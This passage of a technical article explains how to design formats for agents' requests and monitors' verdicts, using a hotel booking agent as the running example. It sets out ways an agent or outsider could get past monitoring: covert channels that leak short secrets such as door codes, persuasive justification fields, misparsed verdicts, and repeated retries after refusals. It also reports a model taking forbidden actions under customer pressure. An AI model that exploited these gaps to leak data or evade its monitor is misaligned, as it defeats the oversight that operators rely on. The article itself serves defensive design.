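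Signing a message doesn't make its contents true either. In its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency NIST tells organisations that rely on data labels to consider whether the labels are accurate, whether anyone could have altered them, and how firmly they are bound to the data. Cryptography can address alteration and binding, but a signed label can still be inaccurate.

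### Counting the valid messages

A narrow format does limit how much an agent, or an outsider steering it, can communicate. If a format allows *M* different messages, the capacity of one message is

*C* = log₂ *M* bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When fields are independent, multiplying the number of values each can take gives the number of possible messages, and adding their bits gives the total bits. Suppose the agent sends the monitor a short report on each email, with a yes or no for whether the guest gave a booking number, one of eight purposes, and an urgency score from 0 to 10.

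| Content | Valid values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight purposes | 8 | 3 bits |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.46 bits |
| The whole report | 2 × 8 × 11 = 176 | about 7.46 bits |
| A note of 200 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

ASCII is the basic English character set, and it has 95 printable characters if the space counts as one.

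The small report can't hold a sentence, but 1,000 requests with one report each can carry about 7,459 bits, or roughly 930 bytes, which is enough for about 150 words of plain text. A monitor that judges each request separately never combines the reports, but someone who can read the whole log might.

These figures are upper limits, and an honest agent would communicate far less. They hold only if each report can be written in exactly one way, because every additional permitted way would add to the count.

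Some agent designs already use capacity in their rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels each value with its source and type and ranks the types by how much information they can hold. A policy can then refuse an untrusted string but let an untrusted yes or no affect an important action, because the outsider's influence is limited to one bit. One bit can still have serious consequences, though, as when the hotel's agent asks whether to cancel a wedding party's forty rooms.

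*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the formula to tool calls. If a check reduces each call to one of *D* declared capabilities or a refusal, its output can carry at most log₂(*D* + 1) bits, or about 3.46 bits with ten capabilities. Metere presents this as a limit on what a manipulated model can leak per call, but the figure counts only the capability's name. A call that sends data to a web address also contains the address and the data, and a developer would have to count those too.

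Having few valid messages also makes exhaustive testing possible. Ten capabilities and a refusal give 11 options per call, so eight calls in a row can form 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. That is few enough that Metere proposes checking them all by program. The hotel could easily run all 176 possible reports through its monitor.

### Short secrets

Security researchers have worried about this kind of leak since at least 1973. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves evidence in the program's results.

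Some leaks use *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's load. Others use what Lampson called *legitimate* channels, such as the bill that the owner has to receive. An agent's request is also a legitimate channel. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but thought that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

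Whether a few bits matter depends on the secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) show in *Covert Channels* that capacity, which they measure as a long-run rate, can be misleading. In one of their examples, each use of a channel takes twice as long as the last, so the long-run rate is zero, but the channel still delivers four bits without error in the first 15 units of time. They therefore propose a *small message criterion*, based on how long the secret is, how quickly it could get out and how accurately it would arrive.

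The hotel's door codes and card numbers are secrets of this kind. A four-digit door code is about 13.3 bits, so it fits in two of the small reports, and a sixteen-digit card number fits in eight. Even a limit of 930 bytes a day would not protect either of them.

A channel's capacity also limits how much a message can help someone guess a secret. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith studied an outsider who gets one guess at a secret with *N* equally likely values. Before any message arrives, the chance of success is 1/*N*. If a program without randomness then produces one of *M* possible outputs, the chance rises to *M*/*N*. If the program answers partly at random, as language models do, the chance is at most *M*/*N* by Smith's formula. One small report could raise the chance of guessing a door code from 0.01% to at most 1.76%.

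Smith also warns against measuring leaks by their average. One of his example programs reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. By the usual average measure, about seven eighths of the information stays hidden, but an outsider would guess the whole secret correctly at least one time in eight.

Designers don't generally expect to eliminate such leaks entirely. A NIST control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* has organisations reduce the capacity of known covert channels to a value they choose. According to the accompanying guidance, quoted in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, removing the channels completely usually hurts performance too much. Moskowitz and Kang similarly write that designers don't want to end up with a "secure brick".

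### Narrowing the format

Numbers need limits as much as text does. A 200-digit number is a valid JSON integer and can carry about 664 bits, half as much as the 200-character note, so the parser should reject any urgency score outside the allowed range, such as 11. NIST recommends similar restrictions for transfers between security domains, including "fully enumerated formats" and limits on field lengths.

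Lists need a maximum length, and forbidding repeats and fixing the order further limits what they can carry. The calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues tested worked with a week of 63 one-hour slots. A list that names each free slot at most once, in chronological order, can carry no more than 63 bits. If slots could repeat and the list had no maximum length, it could carry any number of bits.

Limiting the number of messages reduces the total information an agent can send. At one small report a minute, the hotel's agent could send about 1,340 bytes a day, but at ten reports a day it could send only about nine. Refused requests count towards the total if an outsider can observe them. The choice and order of tool calls also convey information, and the secrecy guarantee proved by Costa and colleagues doesn't cover it. No practical limit is low enough to protect very short secrets such as door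 codes, so the hotel should keep those out of the agent's reach.

How much a series of yes-or-no answers reveals also depends on the questions. Smith compares a password check, which tests whether a guess is exactly right, with a check of whether the secret is larger than the guess. Each answer carries at most one bit, but fourteen well-chosen size comparisons can identify any four-digit code, while fourteen failed exact guesses rule out only fourteen codes. If a tool has to answer questions about a secret, it is much safer to allow only exact-match questions.

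The most effective measure is to have trusted code fill in a field. Lampson called this *masking*. The caller determines whatever the confined program would have put into the channel. If the channel is a bill, the customer writes it. Lampson compares this to a purchase order, where the buyer works out the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can decline the order.

At the hotel, trusted code can look up the customer number from the sender's address, which the mail server records. The agent then can't name the wrong customer, although the hotel still has to verify that the address is genuine. For the reservation, the agent can choose from a numbered list of that customer's bookings, which reduces a field of about 13.3 bits to one bit when there are two bookings. Jacob and colleagues treat file names similarly. The quarantined agent returns only a file's number, and the system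 converts it to a path using a table built before the run. Masking thus prevents some false statements as well as leaks, but the agent can still make the wrong choice between 4471 and 4472.

### The justification field

If a strict format includes one free-text field for the agent to explain itself, the agent, or an outsider who has misled it, can again send the monitor a persuasive sentence. Adding a 200-character justification to the small report raises its capacity from about 7.5 bits to about 1,321, and the typed fields account for less than 1% of the total.

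Shortening the field reduces leaks but does little against persuasion. "Manager approved it" is 19 characters long and contains only letters and spaces, so it would pass a 20-character limit and a ban on special characters.

Three things can replace the field:

- *A reference to a user's message.* The agent gives the number of the message that asked for the action, and trusted code fetches the original text for the monitor. Choosing among 20 messages takes about 4.3 bits. The agent can cite the wrong message, but it can't reword what the user wrote.
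- *A fixed reason code.* Codes work best when trusted code can test them. If the agent gives `duplicate_booking`, the server can check whether the guest has two rooms for the same night. A code such as `guest_request` needs a reference to the guest's message as well.
- *Text shown only to people.* The agent can write an explanation for the hotel's records that the monitor never receives. Poll notes that data can't do damage while programs merely pass it along without interpreting it. The protection ends if someone later asks a model to summarise the records, and people can be persuaded too.

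People who want a model to judge meaning reasonably object that a request such as "cancel the booking I made by mistake" fits no list of codes. This is a good reason to give the monitor the guest's own words, but a weaker reason to give it the agent's account of them, because the monitor is supposed to check the agent. Anthropic's classifier also did worse when the agent's messages and tool results were added to its input.

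In the hotel example, the guest's email is also text from a stranger. A reference to the email stops the agent from inventing a request, but the email can still mislead the monitor. A fixed rule that the sender must own the booking, like the rule for CaMeL, would limit the damage.

The objection is strongest when only the agent knows the reason for an action. For example, a coding agent may want to delete a file because it has discovered that another program can regenerate it. Without that explanation, the monitor lacks a relevant fact. The agent could instead point to the line of code that generates the file, which the monitor could then check. But if strangers can write to the project, this also exposes the monitor to their text.

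Some reasons will fit neither a code nor a reference. For these, a format can include an "other" code that sends the request and the agent's explanation to a person. NIST suggests human review when a fully automatic decision isn't possible. To keep these requests rare enough for people to read, the hotel's developers would need to go through them regularly and add a code, with its own check, for any reason that keeps coming up.

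## Whether a strict format makes models less capable

Narrow formats are of little use if writing in them makes agents do worse work. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent completed fewer tasks mainly because its types left out information. But a model might also reason worse because it has to produce JSON, even when the format has room for everything it needs. This depends partly on how developers impose the format. The strictest method, *constrained decoding*, blocks every token that would make the output invalid.

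### One step of constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds a parser that follows along:

1. From its state after the text so far, the parser works out which tokens could come next in a valid message.
2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called *masking*.
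3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, and the parser moves to its next state.

Suppose the hotel's agent has written `{"action":"cancel_reservation","reservation":` and the schema requires a whole number next. For simplicity, assume that the model assigns probability to only four tokens and that each reservation number is a single token.

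| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `4471` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| `4472` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| `null` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have put the number in quotation marks, which the schema forbids. The mask prevents that and keeps 4471 three times as likely as 4472. It also removes `null`, which may have reflected the model's uncertainty about which reservation the guest meant. The model then has to name one, unless the developer adds a valid way to leave the reservation unspecified.

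### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

JSON's grammar is defined over characters, but a single token can contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the opening quotation mark of the next field name. The parser therefore has to check each candidate token against several grammar rules, and a vocabulary may hold more than 100,000 tokens.

Blocking a token can also push the model into text it has rarely seen. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model about to write "89,000" in a field that allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then write 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

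Masking can even favour a message the model would hardly ever have written. Suppose the purpose of a request must be `guest_request` or `duplicate_booking`, but the model hasn't been told this. It would probably write "guest booked twice", so it starts with `guest` 90% of the time and `duplicate` 10% of the time. Without masking, it would continue `guest` with `_request` only 1% of the time, and `duplicate` with `_booking` 90% of the time. Masking allows only `_request` after `guest`, so the model writes `guest_request` 90% of the time instead of 0.9%.

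| Purpose | Probability without a mask | Share of the valid outputs | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `guest_request` | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| `duplicate_booking` | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

The model gives the second code, which is correct, a much higher probability than the first. But the mask allows `guest`, because a valid code begins that way, and then `_request` is the only way to finish. An ideal decoder would produce the shares in the third column. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) write in *The Format Tax* that doing this exactly is intractable, though researchers have found approximations. Listing the codes in the prompt is a simpler remedy, since the model will then seldom start a phrase it can't finish.

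### Prompting, retrying and enforcing

Developers can also ask for JSON in the prompt without enforcing it, or parse each reply and ask again when it is invalid. Retrying takes time, but an invalid reply is sometimes a sign that the model has misunderstood the task, and a token mask hides that sign. Von Hippel and Miyazono pointed out that some features sold as structured output, such as OpenAI's JSON mode, didn't guarantee that a reply matched the developer's schema.

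Model providers now offer real enforcement. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that uses constrained decoding to guarantee that a tool call's arguments match the schema. The guarantee has several limits:

- *Unsupported features.* According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company supports JSON Schema only with some limitations. Geng and colleagues likewise concluded in 2025 that OpenAI and Google had implemented only the features they could enforce reliably.
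- *Unsupported tools.* Anthropic doesn't allow the strict setting on its toolsets for operating a computer or a browser.
- *Truncated output.* A mask can't make a model finish. If a reply reaches its length limit, it breaks off in the middle of a field even though every token was allowed. This is probably why Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, could parse only 88.4% of one small model's replies to arithmetic problems with enforcement on.
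- *Refusals.* A model that declines a request usually does so in a sentence, and no schema for cancellations allows one. The provider has to return the refusal outside the schema, and the developer's code has to recognise it.

The exact setting also matters. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that 98.8% of GPT-5.6's replies complied with the schema when the model ran in schema mode with the strict option off. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 requests a day would send about 12 invalid ones.

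Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from function signatures to configuration files, and tested six enforcement tools on them. The table shows the share of schemas for which each tool produced valid output. Guidance and XGrammar are open source.

| Schemas | Prompt only | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
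| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

The OpenAI results come from its own model and the other columns from a very small open model, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from schemas it refused. When it accepted a schema for function calls, its output always complied. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced some of them only in part. In the official test suite for JSON Schema, it let through invalid data in 38 of 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance. For an agent's requests, refusing a schema is better than enforcing only part of it, because the developer finds out before anything runs. The tests date from January 2025, and the tools have probably improved since. Geng and colleagues' benchmark comes from the group that develops Guidance.

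Enforcing a format doesn't have to slow a model down. On function calls, Guidance generated tokens more than twice as fast as the unconstrained model, because it doesn't run the model when the grammar allows only one continuation.

### The dispute over accuracy

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format. Will Kurt of dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, published a rebuttal that, according to Geng and colleagues, blamed the decline on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran three of the disputed tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 80.1% without format enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the tool. On the other two tasks, accuracy with enforcement was level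 or slightly higher.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. They gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic and compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The six open models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. The mask mainly raised the share of valid replies, from 55.7% to 92.2%.

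Newer closed models had little trouble. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average with JSON enforced than when they answered freely. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell 59 points when a mask enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders instead of working out the answers. Lee and colleagues suspect OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON. They also warn against applying their results to tool calls, where the format is part of what makes the answer correct.

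Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models in October 2026 and seem at first to contradict even the small cost of masking. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, enforcement always matched or improved accuracy. They explain this with a formula. If *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step of a valid message, then

probability with the mask = probability without the mask / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … )

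In the example with four tokens, *Z* was 0.40. *Z* can't be larger than 1, so masking can't make any valid message less likely, including the correct message if the mask allows it.

The two teams also scored replies differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. When a reply didn't parse, Lee and colleagues still searched it for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong, even if it was correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. Gemma 2 9B therefore scored 0% on arithmetic when they only asked for JSON and 86.7% when they enforced the format. A strict receiver would also reject replies that don't parse, so Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is closer to what happens to an agent's request.

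The formula also implies that valid but wrong messages become more likely. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this in three models with fewer than two billion parameters. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were both valid and correct went from 12.0% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. If an agent's requests followed this pattern, a parser would no longer catch any mistakes, and the monitor would have to find them all by other means.

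Ray's most striking result came from having Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with and without enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. A developer who tracked only validity would have missed the drop. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This result is harder to explain because, by Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a mask that allowed every valid entry would have had nothing to block, so it couldn't have caused the drop. The prompt may have differed, or the mask may have been narrower than the schema, for example by allowing only one order of fields.

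For larger models, enforcement seems to have little effect on content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) covers 21 models. All of them produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On 115 audio tasks, adding enforcement changed the accuracy of three models' values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement didn't always improve validity, and GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Similarly, in *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images, GPT-5 matched the schema in 99.7% of cases when prompted and in 95.0% through OpenAI's structured-output interface. For the older GPT-4o, the interface raised the figure from 92.4% to 99.7%.

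A schema's size is a clearer problem than its strictness. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models of early 2026 to fill in a schema with 369 fields from companies' financial reports, and none returned a valid result. Results were much better with a schema of 13 fields, even though the source documents were 100 to 250 pages long. The hotel's cancellation request has three or four fields, so we can infer little about it from these failures.

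### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a model should do better when it reasons freely before writing the constrained answer. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways on the six open models, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. In the first, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 combinations and reduced it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the second, the model used its hidden reasoning before writing the formatted answer, which helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11.

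Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with reasoning freely before giving a short JSON answer. Format enforcement was on in both cases. The task was to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%. Of the ten models, only Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, scoring 79.6% against 76.4%. For the three strongest models, reasoning freely first added less than four points.

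Switching from free text to the grammar too early can make a model less accurate. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), it cut the reasoning short and lowered accuracy on arithmetic by more than 30%, but made little difference to classification.

Constraints on the answer can also correct slips. In one run a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters produced "oyaa". Such a constraint is riskier for the hotel. If the agent were about to write 4473, a reservation that doesn't exist, a mask limited to the guest's own bookings would make it write 4471 or 4472 instead. Without the mask, the server would reject the number and the agent would have to look again.

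Giving a monitored agent a `reason` field in its request would bring back free text that the agent could use to persuade the monitor. The model can instead think in ordinary language in hidden reasoning or a separate first call, without sending any of that text with the request.

### AGENT-C: rules about the order of tool calls

Some rules, such as "identify the guest before cancelling anything", concern the order of calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called AGENT-C that checks such rules while the agent is writing its next call. In its rule language, the hotel's rule might look like this:

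```
before(
  cancel_reservation(reservation=r), True,
  f:find_guest_by_email(email=.*),
  state(guest_of(r)) == output(f)
)
```

Before the agent cancels a reservation *r*, it must have looked up a guest by email, and the booking system must list *r* under that guest. `True` means that the rule covers every cancellation. With an open model, AGENT-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
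2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, AGENT-C deletes only that argument and has the model write it again.
3. Once the call is complete, AGENT-C fetches the facts that the rules mention, such as the owner of the reservation.
4. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the session can still satisfy the rules if this call goes ahead.
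5. If it can't, AGENT-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

The rules about order therefore apply to a finished call, not to each token. Companies that host closed models don't give outsiders access to the probabilities of all tokens, so with those models AGENT-C can only reject a call and prompt the model again.

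Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. With AGENT-C, every run followed the rules. The last two columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Setting | Runs that followed the rules without AGENT-C | Tasks completed without AGENT-C | Tasks completed with AGENT-C |
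|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of runs without AGENT-C and in none of the runs with it.

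AGENT-C doesn't release calls that break its rules, so the perfect compliance is expected and doesn't show that the rules capture everything in the written policy. The task results are more informative because the agents often found a permitted way to finish. A monitor that only blocked calls would at best have left the number of completed tasks unchanged.

Most of this benefit seems to come from checking and trying again. Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of the shop tasks without AGENT-C, 36.5% when AGENT-C rejected bad calls and prompted again, and 42.1% when it could also step back through the model's tokens. Stepping back also reduced output tokens by up to 54%. AGENT-C increased Qwen3-32B's time per task by 44%, averaged over both settings.

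### Why the receiver still has to parse everything

Enforcement on the agent's side makes valid requests more common, but the hotel's booking server can't determine from a request whether a mask was on when the model wrote it. The agent's framework may have rewritten the request afterwards, or the enforcement tool may have ignored part of the schema, as XGrammar did. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can send requests without using the model. The server therefore has to check every message in full against its own schema. AGENT-C's rules have a similar weakness, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. If a receptionist moves a booking to another guest just after AGENT-C looks up its owner, only the booking system can catch the change.

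If developers follow LangSec's advice and generate both the mask and the server's parser from one schema, malformed requests should be rare, and each one is worth investigating. The cause may be a truncated reply, an outdated copy of the schema, or a sender that bypassed the mask.

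## What a verdict should say and who should read it

The monitor's verdict is also a message, and it has two readers. The *enforcement code*, the part of the framework or executor that runs or stops the action, needs a decision it can't misread. The agent may need to know why the monitor refused, so that it can continue its task safely. An explanation in ordinary language can help the agent, but a program can easily misread a decision written inside that explanation.

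### XACML's four results

Designers of access-control systems have dealt with this for years. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard from an industry consortium, separates the program that decides from the program that enforces, much as agent systems separate the monitor from the enforcement code. A decision has one of four values:

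- *Permit* and *Deny* have their ordinary meanings.
- *NotApplicable* means that no rule covers the request.
- *Indeterminate* means that the evaluation failed, for instance because the booking system didn't answer.

The standard defines three kinds of enforcement program. A *deny-biased* program runs the action only on a Permit, while a *permit-biased* program blocks it only on a Deny. The standard doesn't define how the third, basic kind should respond to NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so two compliant products can treat the same failure in opposite ways.

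In code, the difference between the two biases can be as small as whether the program checks `decision == "permit"` or `decision != "deny"`. The two checks give different results only when the monitor's answer is missing, garbled or unrecognized, so a developer who tests only ordinary requests won't notice which one the program uses.

A missing fact can also turn a refusal into a permission inside the monitor. Suppose a hotel rule denies a cancellation if the guest's list of statuses includes "checked in". If the booking system supplies no statuses, XACML by default gives the rule an empty list, so the rule doesn't apply. To get Indeterminate instead, the rule's author has to set the `MustBePresent` option.

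OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), doesn't depend on XML and keeps the same four results.

### Combining several answers

A monitor often applies several rules to one request, so it also needs a way to combine their results. Suppose one hotel rule permits a cancellation that the guest asked for, and another denies it if the guest has checked in. Four of XACML's combining methods give these results:

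| Method | Guest asked, check-in status unavailable | Guest asked but has checked in | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit is less safe than it sounds. It would cancel the booking of a guest who is already in the room, because a single Permit overrides every Deny. Deny-overrides suits these two rules better, though it can still return Indeterminate or NotApplicable. The hotel can combine the two rules with deny-overrides and then apply deny-unless-permit to the result, which gives Deny in all three cases. OASIS describes deny-unless-permit as particularly useful at the top level of a policy, but it says the same of permit-unless-deny, which would turn every failure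 there into a Permit.

Cedar avoids part of this problem by denying anything that no rule permits. Tools with fewer possible answers can use a simpler method. The source file *rippy_cli/verdict.rs*, from a small tool that checks shell commands, ranks the answers by strictness, from allow to ask to deny. A developer who uses this method has to count a crashed check as a "deny", because if the check drops out of the list, the strictest remaining answer may be "allow".

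### Which answer means "go ahead"

Claude Code's first-stage classifier answers with one token, and "yes" means block. OpenAI added the first version of Codex's reviewer in March 2026, in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*. It gave a risk score from 0 to 100, and Codex approved any action that scored below 80. An example in *Rail Outcomes*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, uses a safety score and blocks anything below 0.7. A developer who connected one product's monitor to another's enforcement code could therefore reverse every verdict.

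NVIDIA dealt with this by requiring each check to return `allow`, `block` or `transform`, instead of letting its software infer a decision from a number or a true-or-false value. A check can add a reason and supporting data, such as a score, but developers are not supposed to base the decision on them.

The `transform` verdict replaces the checked text with an edited version, for example to remove private details. NVIDIA's software doesn't apply the edit when it streams text to the user as the model writes it. XACML is stricter about permissions that come with extra duties, called *obligations*: the enforcement program may run the action only if it can interpret the obligations and carry them out. For an agent's request, it is simpler for the monitor to refuse and let the agent write a new one. If the monitor edited the request, the executor would carry out something the agent never asked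 for.

The first Codex format also allowed a verdict to contradict itself. Besides the score, the reviewer returned a risk level (low, medium or high), a rationale and a list of evidence. The enforcement code used only the score, so it would have approved a verdict with a "high" risk level and a score of 42. Stating the decision in only one field prevents this kind of contradiction.

OpenAI has since changed the fields. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, lists the ones that Codex sent to other programs in April:

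- a status, which is `inProgress`, `approved`, `denied` or `aborted`
- a risk level, which can now also be `critical`
- an estimate of how far the user authorised the action
- a free-text rationale

Only the status is required, and OpenAI marked the format as unstable. Two of the four statuses are neither an approval nor a refusal, so a program that stopped only on `denied` would treat an unfinished review as permission.

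Separating risk from authorisation makes the decision easier to check. As Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), Codex can run low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and Codex always refuses critical-risk actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also gives the user's authorisation as grounds for approving a high-risk action.

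### Extracting a decision from free text

Suppose the hotel's monitor replies in prose and the enforcement code searches the reply for the word "allow". The monitor writes, "The guest asks us to allow a late arrival, so this cancellation is a mistake." The code finds "allow" and cancels the booking. Monitors often have good reason to quote the request they are judging, so the searched text can include words from the agent or from a stranger's email. Searching for a rarer word makes accidents less likely, but the code still can't distinguish the monitor's own words from a quotation.

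Some tools extract verdicts from longer text. The open-source command checker *longline 0.15.3* looks for a line with ALLOW or ASK among other output, such as a program's name and version number. If it can't find a readable answer, it asks the user, so at least an empty reply doesn't count as permission.

The first Codex reviewer was told to return only JSON, but its parser also accepted JSON with prose around it. If the full reply wasn't valid JSON, the parser tried the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one. According to a code comment, this was meant to tolerate small formatting errors during internal use. If the reviewer had quoted a JSON request before giving its verdict, the extracted text would have contained two objects and failed to parse, so Codex would have refused the action. That failure would have been safe, but the parser still accepted messages that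 its schema didn't allow.

A more reliable verdict appears in a fixed position and takes one of a finite set of values, and the enforcement code rejects everything else. Claude Code's single-token answer is close to this. A monitor that needs to reason can do so first and then write its decision in a separate short message, and the enforcement code receives only that message. Constrained decoding can keep the message valid. The permitted values should include "not enough information", so that an uncertain monitor doesn't have to guess.

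### Late verdicts and repeated refusals

Claude Code, Codex and Chrome all let an agent try something else after a refusal, but not indefinitely.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A reason and an instruction to find a safer path | A rationale and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by other means | Feedback for a new plan |
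| Late or malformed verdict | Not described | The action doesn't run | Not described |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn | "Repeated failures" |
| What happens at the limit | The user takes over, or the process ends if no user is present | Codex ends the turn | The planner can return control to the user |

The first version of Codex's reviewer had 90 seconds to answer. If it took longer, crashed or returned something unreadable, Codex recorded the maximum risk score of 100 and refused the action. Codex still blocks the action after a timeout, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026). But OpenAI now reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that can't tell the two apart may abandon a permitted task because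 the reviewer was down, or keep retrying an action that the reviewer refused.

Failing closed makes the agent depend on the monitor being available. Vaughan reports that a compatibility problem with Microsoft's Azure service caused some Codex reviews to fail. Refusing an action is also sometimes less safe than allowing it. If a guest reports a lost key card while the monitor is down, refusing the agent's request to deactivate the card leaves it working. A developer can write a fixed rule in advance that exempts only such actions from review, which is safer than letting every action run whenever the monitor fails.

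The limits on refusals matter because the more often an agent tries a dangerous request, the more likely the monitor is to miss one. If the monitor misses 17% of them, Anthropic's figure for real oversteps, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, in three attempts and about 98% in 20. Attempts to do the same thing aren't independent, so the true figures are probably lower, but the calculation suggests that stopping after three refusals in a row does more good than stopping after 20 in total. Honest agents should seldom reach the limit of 20, because at Anthropic's 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked requests, 20 mistaken refusals would take about 5,000 harmless requests on average.

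Both coding products need a second limit because an approved action resets the count of consecutive refusals. Claude Code's second limit counts refusals over the whole session. Codex's is looser in one respect because it counts only refusals in the last 50 reviews, so an agent could receive nine refusals in every 50 reviews and continue for as long as the turn lasted.

In Parker's description of Chrome, the planner is the component that can return control to the user. The planner has read the web pages, so an instruction hidden in them that hijacked it might also stop it from doing so. A counter in ordinary code wouldn't have this weakness.

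Codex also lets the user overrule a refusal. The user picks the action from a list of recent refusals, and this approves one retry of exactly that action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

### Reasons that go back to the agent

OpenAI's first reviewer sent the agent the same message after every refusal: the risk was unacceptable, the agent mustn't try to reach the same outcome another way, and it should find a safer alternative or ask the user. The rationale for each refusal went into a separate warning. Vaughan reports that by April, OpenAI had added the rationale to the message sent to the agent.

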